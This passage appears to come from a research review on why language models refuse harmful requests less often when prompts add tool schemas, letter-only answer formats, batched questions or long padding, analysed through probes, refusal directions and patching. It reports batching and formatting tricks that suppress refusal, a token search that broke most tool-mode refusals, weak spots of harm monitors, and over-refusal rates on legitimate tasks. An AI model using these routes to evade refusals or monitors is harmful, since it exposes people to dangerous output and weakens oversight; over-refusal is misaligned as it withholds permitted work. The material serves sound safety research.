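The result at strength 4 supports a causal role for the schema shift, but the reported test did not include a random direction of the same length as a control. Subtracting the schema direction also pushes the activations towards refusal, because that direction points partly away from it. This push might have countered the original drop whatever its cause. The researchers then built SafeKeep, a safeguard that judges requests using the plain-text descriptions.

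### Choosing a letter instead of refusing

A multiple-choice exam restricts the reply much more than a tool does. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied the effect of this format using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also removed the answer options, reworded questions where necessary, and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each open-ended question several times.

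In the open-ended form, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. The models almost never refused when the prompt supplied the options and asked for only a letter, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused.

The team followed the decision through the layers with a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. For open-ended questions, the probability of "I", which begins nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18. Qwen showed the same pattern at later layers.

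Results were similar for the refusal direction in Llama. At layer 11, the questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction in open-ended form, but only about 0.035 as multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.03 or so for ordinary harmless prompts. In Qwen, the difference was small and noisy, and was based on a few dozen questions.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for selecting an answer suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the refusal score was already low at layer 11, several layers before the model settled on a letter, and later layers cannot change earlier ones. Something in the multiple-choice prompt must have weakened or shifted the refusal signal first.

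Their causal test examined an even later stage. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each one promoted the four answer letters, and disabled the top ten, which lay roughly between layers 24 and 31. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, disabling the top ten heads did not restore refusal.

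This shows that letters and refusals compete to be the first word of the reply, but not that the letter-promoting heads weaken refusal inside the model. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so "I" could become more likely simply because the four letters became less likely. Zhong and Li provide separate evidence that a process in the late layers can block refusal, but they created that process artificially by adding a vector.

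A simpler change to the prompt, an instruction to reply with only a letter, had a much larger effect. When the prompt gave the question and its options but no instruction about the form of the answer, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 on the questions that Llama usually refused. The instruction cut it to about 0.05. This held for three wordings of the instruction, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left much of the refusal in place, so the listed options are not the main cause of the drop. The drop occurs because the model mostly follows the instruction, which rules out the words of a refusal.

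Comparisons between formats can also mislead when the formats are scored differently. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, because a program scored one format and a language model judged the other. Epifantsev and colleagues also counted refusals differently in the two formats. Their test of the letter-only instruction avoids this problem because it tracks the probability of the same word with the same options present.

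Both of their models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy ten models lost on maths, science, logic and writing when a prompt asked for structured output. Most open-weight models lost some accuracy, but recent closed-weight models lost almost none. The study did not test refusal, so its results are only a reason to be cautious about assuming that the leading models of 2026 share the weakness.

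If the effect generalises, it could matter for batch prompts. A developer who puts ten questions in one prompt usually wants answers that a program can separate, such as a JSON list with one short entry per question. That formatting instruction might make the model less likely to refuse the phishing request, even if the nine other questions had no effect. This is an inference, because each multiple-choice prompt contained only one question.

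### One refusal direction across many tasks

A refusal direction learned from simple requests would be of little use if each new task or format had its own. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) report more encouraging results in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They placed harmless, sensitive and harmful texts inside tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing, with one task per prompt. They distinguished refusal of harmful requests from over-refusal, where a model declines a legitimate task, such as translating a violent sentence, because of the text it contains.

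In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one direction lowered refusal of harmful requests across tasks from 65% to 20%, in line with the single-direction result of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). The same ablation lowered over-refusal less, from 55% to 25%. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusal but also reduced refusal of harmful requests to 30%.

The activations may explain why over-refusal depends on the task. By the middle layers, prompts had grouped mainly by task, and the over-refused prompts were in their own task's group, a short distance from the prompts that the model answered. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which each task follows its own path through the layers and refusal is a small shift away from that path.

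When the researchers extended the work to twelve tasks, over-refusal rates also varied widely depending on the task. Llama over-refused 37% of translation prompts and 28% of sentiment prompts, but under 2% of prompts that asked it to label parts of speech or shuffle words. A narrow answer format does not always prevent refusal, since the sentiment prompts asked for one of three words, which is nearly as restrictive as asking for a letter.

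The contrast between one shared direction and many separate ones is clear only in Llama. For each model, the team measured how much of a set of task directions the best single direction captured.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The figures for harmful requests are similar in all three models, which makes that half of the finding fairly secure. In Qwen and Gemma, a single direction captured over-refusal almost as well.

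### Can both findings be right?

Both sides of this disagreement include results from Llama 3.1 8B. The chat direction fit the model poorly when the prompt contained schemas, but a single direction worked for harmful requests across ordinary tasks. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the researchers added to the prompts or how they measured the result.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Capturing 79.7% of a set of directions does not mean that the directions are identical. If k directions of equal length all have the same cosine c with one another, the best single direction captures this share of them:

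share = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

With six tasks, 79.7% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76, and 46.9% to about 0.36. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues computed a harm-based refusal direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts in five models.

| Model | Cosine between chat and tool directions | Projection onto chat direction with tools | Unsafe calls stopped by resetting the projection |
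|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | Lower | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | Lower | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | Lower | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 0.39 | Lower | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | No clear change | 13% |

In Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, tools changed the refusal direction about as much as switching between ordinary tasks seems to. Researchers could reasonably call such directions either universal or shifted. But in Command R and Llama 70B, the direction turned much further.

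Llama 70B illustrates the shift view well. Its projection onto the chat direction hardly changed when tools were present, so a monitor tracking the average score would have detected nothing, and resetting the score stopped few unsafe calls. But lower scores still predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.864, the highest of the five models. A direction can evidently remain useful for predicting unsafe calls after it has lost most of its value for preventing them. Rotation doesn't explain why resetting also failed in Mistral and Qwen, though, since the two directions were well aligned in those models. A competing process or some other dimension of refusal seems a more likely explanation for them.

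Tools may turn the direction further than ordinary tasks do because they change the kind of reply the prompt calls for. The direction is a difference in means, so it depends on the harmless prompts as much as on the harmful ones. In the invented example from the first section, the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (2, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). Suppose that tools leave the harmful average where it was but move the harmless one to (5, −2), because the model is now preparing a function call instead of a sentence. The difference becomes (0, 5), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the original, so the direction has turned even though the harmful average is the same. Translation and sentiment analysis both end in ordinary text, so they would cause less of this rotation.

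Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of layer. Maskey and colleagues took their shared direction from layer 11 of 32, while Gupta and colleagues read theirs more than 80% of the way through each model, where the activations are more closely tied to the next word and so to the form of the reply. A refusal signal could be much the same across formats in the middle of a model and still differ near the end.

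The effect of ablating a refusal direction also depends on the prompts used to estimate it. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal in their study suppressed refusal broadly, while ablating the safety direction alone did not. A direction estimated from varied prompts may capture what they share and leave out what is specific to each. If so, it would suit a prompt with several tasks or instructions better than a direction estimated from short, plain requests.

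None of this accounts well for the neutral instructions. A request for a particular tone still calls for ordinary prose, and the model still makes a single decision about whether to help, so a large rotation of the refusal direction would be surprising. Yet the original vector failed to restore refusal. Qwen3 1.7B may have a less stable refusal direction than larger models. Recomputing the vector with the neutral instructions present, and steering with it at the same layer and strength, would show whether the direction had moved or whether the instructions had an effect that no refusal vector could overcome.

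## Is the harm signal lost or left unused?

A model that complies with a harmful request once it has tools may have lost the signal that the request is harmful, or it may still carry the signal but refuse less often. The two most detailed studies of tools seem to disagree about which happens, although both tested Llama 3.1 8B and got similar measurements on it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* concludes that harm stays readable and that tools change how the model converts it into a refusal, whereas *Tool Specifications Matter* concludes that tool schemas weaken the refusal signal.

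### The same model in both tool studies

Both teams computed a direction from chat prompts and used it to score agent prompts. They then computed a second direction from the agent prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues took their requests from AgentHarm, and the schema study used the ToolSafety dataset.

| Llama 3.1 8B | AgentHarm requests | ToolSafety requests |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of chat direction on chat prompts | 0.947 | 0.927 |
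| AUROC of chat direction on agent prompts | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| AUROC of agent direction on agent prompts | 0.892 | 0.834 |
| Share of the drop that refitting recovers | 60% | 50% |
| Harmful requests refused in chat | 94% | 58% |
| Harmful requests refused as an agent | 10% | 3% |

In both datasets, the chat direction separates harmful from harmless requests less well when tools are present, and refitting recovers half of the drop or slightly more. After refitting, AUROC is still 0.055 below its chat value on AgentHarm and 0.093 below it on ToolSafety. The scores fell, as the schema study stresses, but they are still far better than guessing, as Rodríguez's team stresses.

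The disagreement is also partly about names. Each team computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token before the reply. Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a harm direction and the schema study calls it a refusal direction, so a "preserved harm signal" and a "weakened refusal signal" can be the same measurement.

Neither team's AUROC figures can show whether the loss is large enough to explain why refusals nearly disappeared, because the measurements have three limitations.

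### A fixed probe can miss a signal that has moved

A probe is a direction or small classifier used to detect a property from activations. The schema study kept its chat direction fixed while adding the parts of the agent prompt one at a time, because a new direction for each version could have hidden the effect of the format. However, a fixed probe gives worse results both when the signal weakens and when its direction changes, so worse results alone don't show which happened.

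Chat training rotated Gemma 3's harm direction by 73 degrees, but Llorente-Saguer found that the versions before and after training each had their own harm direction with an AUROC above 0.969, so the signal had moved but could still be detected.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much damage turning can do. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations scatter around their averages in bell curves, with the same spread in every direction. Using z, the function that converts a share into standard deviations, the two probes are then related by:

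z(AUROC of fixed probe) = cos(fixed, refitted) × z(AUROC of refitted probe)

In Rodríguez's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the chat and agent directions had a cosine of 0.22. With a refitted AUROC of 0.892, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.61 for the chat direction, but the measured value was 0.809. Real activations evidently don't spread equally in all directions, and the cosine between two directions poorly predicts how much of the harm signal a fixed probe has missed.

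Refitting doesn't always improve the probe either. Across Rodríguez's eight models, it raised AUROC on agent prompts in four and lowered it in the other four, with the largest drop in Ministral 3 8B, from 0.867 to 0.820. Refitting can lower AUROC because a difference in means depends only on the two averages and ignores how widely the prompts scatter around them. A better method might achieve an AUROC above 0.892 or 0.834 with the same activations, so some of the loss that remains after refitting may come from the probe rather than the model.

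### A refitted probe can find information the model does not use

A probe refitted on prompts that contain several tasks can learn any difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including differences that don't affect whether the model refuses.

In Rodríguez's smaller privacy test, a direction fitted to tool prompts in Qwen3 8B perfectly separated requests to leak private information from harmless requests (AUROC 1.000), yet the model refused none of the requests to leak. The direction could have separated the two groups by wording alone, because the harmless requests explicitly asked for an update with no private or confidential information. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model represented each violation internally but did not act on it.

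A model can also represent harm without having learned to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral-Mamba 7B, an attention-free code model with little safety training. A probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model rarely refused. Amplifying its refusal direction never produced a refusal at any strength that left the output coherent. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) also tested separately whether a signal can be read from a model and whether the model causally uses it, and found that the two do not always coincide in models that accept audio.

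The probe's weights don't reveal which information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. The researchers broke the probe into simpler features and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the features whose directions were closest to the probe's. Truth is a different property from harm, but the same problem applies to any probe that nobody has tested by intervention.

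### AUROC can hide a shift that all prompts share

AUROC stays the same when tools lower every score by the same amount, even though fewer harmful prompts then score above a fixed threshold. The invented example below uses four harmful and four harmless prompts to compare this shift with two other changes that have the same effect on refusal.

| Change | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Refuses above | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused |
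|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat) | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| All scores fall by 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 1 of 4 |
| Refusal threshold rises by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 |

AUROC identifies only the case in which harmful scores fall alone. It doesn't distinguish a fall in both harmful and harmless scores, where the model's signal is weaker, from a higher threshold, where the signal is unchanged. The raw scores distinguish these two cases.

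The raw scores changed in both tool studies. In Rodríguez's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the harm score fell by 0.70 standard deviations with tools. The score along a typical random direction changed more, by 1.57 standard deviations, but the fall in the harm score could still weaken refusal.

In the schema study, mostly the harmful scores fell. When the prompt described its tools in plain text, harmful requests scored well above harmless ones at the first token of the reply. When the prompt used schemas, the harmful scores dropped towards the harmless ones. Llama therefore lost some of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, in addition to any shift that all requests shared.

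### Harm readings follow refusal closely

AUROC can also be high when harm readings are weak on the requests that a model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Two human annotators checked a sample and judged that the three versions were requests for the same thing in at least 97% of cases. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 71 direct and 12 blunt versions.

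Karne then read the harm direction at the end of each request, measuring it in standard deviations above the average for 10,000 ordinary prompts.

| Wording | Harm reading, answered requests | Harm reading, refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Direct | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Blunt | +1.5 | +4.9 |

At every level, the answered requests had much lower readings than the refused ones. When the model refused a request's direct form but answered its indirect form, the indirect form's reading was on average 2.4 standard deviations lower. The harm and refusal signals fell together here, unlike in the jailbreaks where Zhao and colleagues found a high harm signal and a low refusal signal.

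A monitor based on this reading also does worse on the requests that the model answers. On the indirect requests, Karne's version of Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.83. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 66% of the requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those that Gemma answered. Llama's AUROC of 0.809 on agent prompts is about as high, but its readings could also be weak on most of the requests that it carried out.

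The harm reading may partly measure how bluntly a request is worded. Karne tested this in a guard model, Qwen3Guard, by computing the average change in activations between indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests. Adding that change to the guard's activations for indirect harmful requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 96%, although the text stayed the same. The guard seems to treat bluntness as evidence of harm. But bluntness doesn't explain the whole pattern in Gemma, because answered and refused requests differed even when they were equally blunt.

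None of Karne's prompts were crowded. Adding a sum or a tool schema doesn't change the wording of the phishing request, so these results don't show that crowding lowers its harm reading. But they show that comparing refusals requires the harm readings of individual requests as well as one AUROC for the whole set.

### Dangerous topics and harmful requests

Probes can also respond to a dangerous subject when the request isn't harmful. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted harm directions for five models on standard harmful and harmless datasets, then applied them to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For instance, one request might ask how to deploy a piece of malware and the other how to analyse it during an authorised investigation.

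AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on the broad datasets but only between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The lowest figure came from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with modified refusal training. Its probe still scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in 58 of the 70 pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. The threshold Schwarz set on the broad data blocked all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. It blocked none of a standard set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which contained alarming words.

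Directions like these may mostly detect risky subject matter. A crowded prompt could therefore get a high harm score because the model represents that it is about phishing, even if the model doesn't represent that the user wants to defraud someone. The ToolSafety requests are a better test of this distinction because each harmless version is a minimal rewrite of a harmful one. That similarity may also make the two versions harder to separate, which could partly explain the lower AUROC figures in the schema study.

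The activations do contain the finer distinction. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs in the three models tested. However, a classifier given only which words and word pairs each request contained reached 0.955, so much of what the probes recovered may have been vocabulary. A version of the difference in means that also accounts for the spread of the activations reached 0.945 to 0.974 without any training on the pairs. Schwarz changed the training data, the chat template and the way of combining tokens at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. It still shows that an apparent loss of signal can depend heavily on the probe.

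### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Three measurements on the same prompts would show whether the harm signal has weakened, whether it has changed direction, or whether the model acts on it less readily. Researchers would compare fixed probes with refitted ones, restore the original signal by patching, and compare refusal rates at equal harm scores. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

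| Effect of crowding | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Patching in the original signal | Refusal at equal scores on the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal weakens | Reads less | Reads less | Restores refusal | Unchanged |
| Signal turns away from the direction that later layers respond to | Reads less | Reads as much as before | Restores refusal | Unchanged |
| Refusal threshold rises | Reads as much as before | Reads as much as before | Has little effect | Lower |

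Llama 3.1 8B fits none of these pure cases. The fixed probe gives lower harm scores, refitting it recovers part of the difference, and the model refuses less often even at equal harm scores. A weaker harm signal, a change in the signal's direction and a higher threshold for refusing may each explain part of the drop in refusals.

Researchers should report raw probe scores for harmful and harmless requests alongside AUROC, and test each refitted probe on requests that were not used to fit it. A classifier that uses only the words of the requests would show how well the two kinds can be separated without the model's activations.

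Patching tests whether the harm signal affects the model's behavior. A researcher runs the phishing request alone, saves the part of the activation that lies along the harm direction, and inserts it while the model processes the same request among other tasks. If the model then refuses the request, the weaker signal was a cause of its compliance. The natural place to insert the saved part is just before the model starts answering the phishing request, because the model could refuse there and still answer the other tasks.

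Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test by resetting the refusal projection of tool prompts. The reset stopped only a minority of unsafe calls in four of five models. In most of the cases where it did stop an unsafe call, the model made no call at all, and 80 to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The reset therefore affected whether a model acted more than how safely it acted. It covered one direction at one layer, so its failures don't rule out a loss of the harm signal elsewhere. Patching in more of the original activation would address that, but it might also carry over the information that the original prompt had no tools. As a control, the same patch taken from harmless prompts should leave legitimate tool calls intact.

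Rodríguez's comparison at equal harm scores is the best evidence so far for a higher threshold. But if the probe is less accurate on tool prompts, their scores will be noisier, and two prompts with equal scores may carry different amounts of the harm signal. Repeating the comparison with several probes would show whether the gap depends on the choice of probe.

With tools, refusal was rare below a certain harm score and common above it, with an almost step-like rise. In chat, refusal was high at nearly every score. If the models had stopped using the harm signal, it would not predict refusal with tools so sharply. For these models, a higher threshold for refusal with tools therefore describes the pattern better than a signal left unused.

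Refusals that survive the addition of tools are also easier to break than refusals in chat. For each model, Rodríguez's team chose 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, then searched automatically for a string of tokens that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke 83% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals with tools and none of those in chat. Either a weaker signal or a higher threshold would leave the score closer to the point where refusal fails, so this result fits both explanations. Running the same search after patching the chat signal into the tool prompts could help distinguish them, because the refusals should become about as hard to break as they are in chat only if the cause is a weaker signal.

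## Is the cause the number of tasks, the length or the format?

The tool studies gave the model one request at a time, so they can't show what happens when a harmful question shares a prompt with other questions. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Safety in Batches?*, controlling for length, position and the share of harmful questions. They measured harm and refusal signals in the model's activations.

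### One harmful question among eleven sums

The harmful questions came from two standard test sets, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Each question appeared near the start of a list with 11 school-level maths problems. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three guard models labelled it harmful. The table gives the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | JailbreakBench, alone | In a batch of 12 | StrongREJECT, alone | In a batch of 12 |
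|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 55% | 0.6% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 65% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 82% | 0.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0% | 52% | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% | 0.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% | 0.6% | 59.1% |

The team queried the commercial models in April 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Server batching, in which the hardware processes separate prompts side by side, is different from batch prompting and matters much less. In a local test, Kadadekar found that server batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels (*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*).

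The batches differed from the plain questions in another way. They also carried instructions that discouraged refusals and set a fixed form for each answer. To find out whether these instructions were enough by themselves, Kim's team gave them with a single question. For Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, the rates of harmful answers were:

| | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
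| One question | 2% | 3% |
| Twelve questions | Not reported | 55% |

The instructions alone clearly aren't sufficient to cause the failures, and the same control gave 1% in Phi-4, GPT-5.3 and Claude. Kim and colleagues conclude that the batch structure is the main driver, but they can't establish this without the empty cell, which would test the extra questions without the instructions. A rate of 50% there would mean that the extra questions explain nearly everything, while 5% would mean that neither change does much alone and the failures come from the combination. A combined effect is plausible, because neutral instructions can lower refusal of single requests, and an instruction to reply with only a letter nearly eliminated refusal in this same Llama model.

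### Changing the prompt but not the number of questions

The rate of harmful answers rose steeply as the first few questions were added to the batch, then levelled off. Going from 12 questions to 90 did not raise it further in Llama or Qwen. Length alone also had little effect. Adding irrelevant text to a 12-question prompt, which lengthened it from 936 tokens to 4,000, changed Qwen's rate from 82% to 79%.

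This is good evidence against length as the main cause. However, both tests started from 12 questions, where the rate had already levelled off, so an effect of length would have been hard to see. Padding a batch of two or three questions would be a more sensitive test.

The number of questions can't be the whole cause, because the position of the harmful question had a large effect even when the number stayed the same. In lists of seven questions, Llama gave harmful answers 48% of the time when the harmful question came second and 5% when it came last. Moving the harmful question from first to last lowered the rate from 37% to 3% in Phi-4 and from 51% to 33% in GPT-5.3.

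These results count against the idea that a run of harmless answers makes a model keep helping. If it did, a harmful question should be most successful in last place, after six solved problems, but it was least successful there in all three models.

Another test used maths problems that already had their answers filled in. Llama gave no harmful answers with either 12 or 128 of these in the prompt. Including a lot of maths is evidently not enough to stop it refusing, and perhaps the problems must be unsolved. However, this test used a different template, and in such prompts the harmful question normally comes after the examples, which was the safest position in the batches.

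When the number of harmful questions in a batch of 12 rose from one to three, the rate of harmful answers fell from 55% to 32% in Llama and from 52% to zero in GPT-5.3. Dilution predicts this if it depends on the share of questions that are harmful. The harmful share of the words is a weaker explanation, because padding cut that share by about three-quarters in Qwen and changed almost nothing. Extra harmful questions also give a model more chances to detect harm, so the drop may not be due to the share at all.

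The subject of the harmless questions also mattered. Phi-4 gave harmful answers in 65% of batches with maths problems but only 12% of batches with questions related to the harmful one. The figures were 55% and 31% for Llama, and 52% and 42% for GPT-5.3. Wang and Sun's memory experiments suggested the opposite, that similar items would interfere most. Related questions may have led to fewer harmful answers because harmless questions about a dangerous subject also raise the harm signal, since harm probes often respond to the subject.

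The maths scores are evidence against the capacity view. If the extra questions had used up capacity that refusal needs, the answers to those questions should have got worse too. Llama's accuracy did fall, from 83.3% on single problems to 76.4% in batches. But Phi-4 lost only 0.6 points and GPT-5.3 gained 0.6, while both went from almost no harmful answers to more than half. Simple coin-flip puzzles also led Llama to give harmful answers as often as the maths problems did, in 57% of batches.

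### Where the harm signal fades

Kim and colleagues trained two linear probes at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B on single harmful and harmless prompts. One was applied at the last token of the harmful question and the other at the last token of the whole prompt. In batches of questions, the probe at the harmful question gave a 0.907 probability of harm. The probe at the end of the prompt gave 0.846 with two questions, 0.422 with six and 0.171 with ten.

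The probe's steady reading at the question provides limited information, because later questions can't affect it. The main finding is the drop at the end of the prompt, but the signal there may have weakened or changed direction. The team did not refit the probe on batches or patch the original signal back in.

The timing of the measurement is another problem. In the main experiments with Llama, the harmful question came second, so the score at the end of the prompt could be low even if the model went on to refuse that question. The cosine with the refusal direction also fell as batches grew, but it has the same problem.

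Models attended more to the harmful question when they answered it than when they refused, which is hard to reconcile with simple dilution. But some of the extra attention is probably a result of answering, because a model has to draw on a question to answer it but can give a stock refusal using very little of it. The finding also doesn't show whether information about harm reached the position where a refusal would have to begin.

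Questions in a batch can affect one another. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) found a few attention heads in a small Llama model that carry the influence of one question into the answers to others.

Turning on Qwen3 8B's written reasoning reduced harmful answers from 82% to 65%. In one published example, the model identified the question as unsafe in its reasoning, considered refusing, and then answered anyway. That looks like a raised threshold for refusal. On the capacity view, the safety check should have been missing from the reasoning. One example can't show how common this is.

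Training could raise a model's threshold for refusing when a prompt contains a batch of questions. Refusing all 12 questions because one is harmful withholds 11 useful answers, and that loss grows with the number of questions but not with the amount of filler. Kim's team scored different replies with four reward models, which developers use during training to rate a model's output. As batches grew, answering everything began to score higher than refusing everything, and a reply that refused only the harmful question lost much of its lead. This evidence is indirect because the six chat models were not trained with these reward models.

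Lost usefulness can't be the full explanation, because guard models failed too. A guard model doesn't withhold any useful answers when it flags a prompt, but Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the harmful questions when they were asked alone and only 27% in batches of nine. The harm signal therefore seems to weaken, at least in guard models, in addition to any change in the threshold.

### Very long prompts and merged turns

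Kim's padded batches stopped at 4,000 tokens, while the agents in *When Refusals Fail* had up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its original rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate stayed fairly steady until the model approached its maximum length.

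These refusals are hard to interpret because the agents were also losing the ability to do harmless tasks. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks had fallen from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They reached all four models through commercial interfaces, so they could not read activations, and the providers' filters may have affected the results.

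One of the four kinds of padding comes close to separating the effect of extra tasks from the effect of length. It consisted of descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them. GPT-4.1 nano completed less of the harmful tasks with this padding than with random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia text, which could reflect more refusals or more confusion. Also, tasks that an agent should ignore aren't concurrent tasks, and some of the descriptions were themselves harmful.

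For *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) divided the same material in two ways. They wrote 195 conversations about everyday hazards, each with three or four user turns. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later proposes to slice tomatoes on it. The researchers then merged the user's messages and images from each conversation into a single request.

Across 16 multimodal models, the average share of conversations that a model handled safely went from 57.4% to 56.2%. Seven models improved and nine got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved the most, by 6.5 points, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash declined the most, by 10.8 points. Ten of the changes were smaller than three points and could be ordinary variation between runs, but the largest gains and losses are probably real.

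Merging the turns also removed the model's intermediate replies. This left the model fewer chances to warn the user early, but also fewer chances to fail, since one unsafe reply at any turn counted against the whole conversation. The messages all belonged to one task and no user wanted anything harmful, so the test measures noticing a risk more than refusing a request. Still, its results don't support the idea that packing material into one prompt reliably makes models less safe.

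### What each study varied

The better controls for length, in the guard-model study by Chen and colleagues and in *Tool Specifications Matter*, apply to single requests. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, length accounted for less than half of the loss. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested combinations of the number of retrieved documents (three, five or seven) and the mix of harmful and harmless documents, but each prompt contained only one question.

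In the table, "linked" means a factor changed only because another did. An open task is one the model is asked to complete.

| Study | Open tasks | Length | Harmful share | Format | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, batch size | Varied | Linked | Linked | Fixed | Harmful answers, harm and refusal scores |
| Kim and colleagues, padded batches | Fixed | Varied | Linked | Fixed | Harmful answers |
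| Kim and colleagues, one to three harmful questions | Fixed | Roughly fixed | Varied | Fixed | Harmful answers |
| Li and colleagues | Varied | Linked | No harmful text | Fixed | Accuracy, reasoning per task |
| Chen and colleagues, guard models | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Verdicts, attention |
| *Tool Specifications Matter* | Fixed | Varied | Linked | Varied | Refusals, refusal scores |
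| *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | Fixed | Linked | Linked | Varied | Refusals, harm scores |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fixed | Linked | Linked | Varied together with wording | Tool calls, refusal scores |
| *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* | Instructions added | Linked | Linked | Linked | Refusals, several directions |
| *When Refusals Fail* | Fixed | Varied | Linked | Fixed | Refusals, task completion |
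| *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Deng and colleagues | Fixed | Roughly fixed | Roughly fixed | Turns merged | Safe handling of hazards |

None of these studies makes the most important comparison, which is between a harmful question in a thousand tokens of filler and the same question among 11 others, also in a thousand tokens. Kim and colleagues did compare their batches with an existing attack that surrounds one request with a long text. On Llama, the attack obtained harmful answers 40% of the time with 6,654 tokens, while the batches reached 55% with 906. But the two kinds of prompt differed in much more than the number of questions.

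Prompts that combine several questions with tool schemas are also untested, as are combinations of different reply formats and numbers of questions. The only internal readings from batches come from prompts in which the number of questions, the length and the harmful share all changed together.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment would fill these gaps by testing every combination of the factors. It has to deal with a constraint first:

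harmful share = harmful tokens / total tokens

If the harmful request always has 50 tokens, lengthening the prompt from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens also cuts the request's share of the prompt from 2.5% to 0.6%. To vary prompt length and share independently, researchers need the same request written at several lengths. With versions of 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, they could test shares of 2.5% and 5% at both prompt lengths. Human annotators would have to confirm that the longer versions ask for the same thing and are no less harmful.

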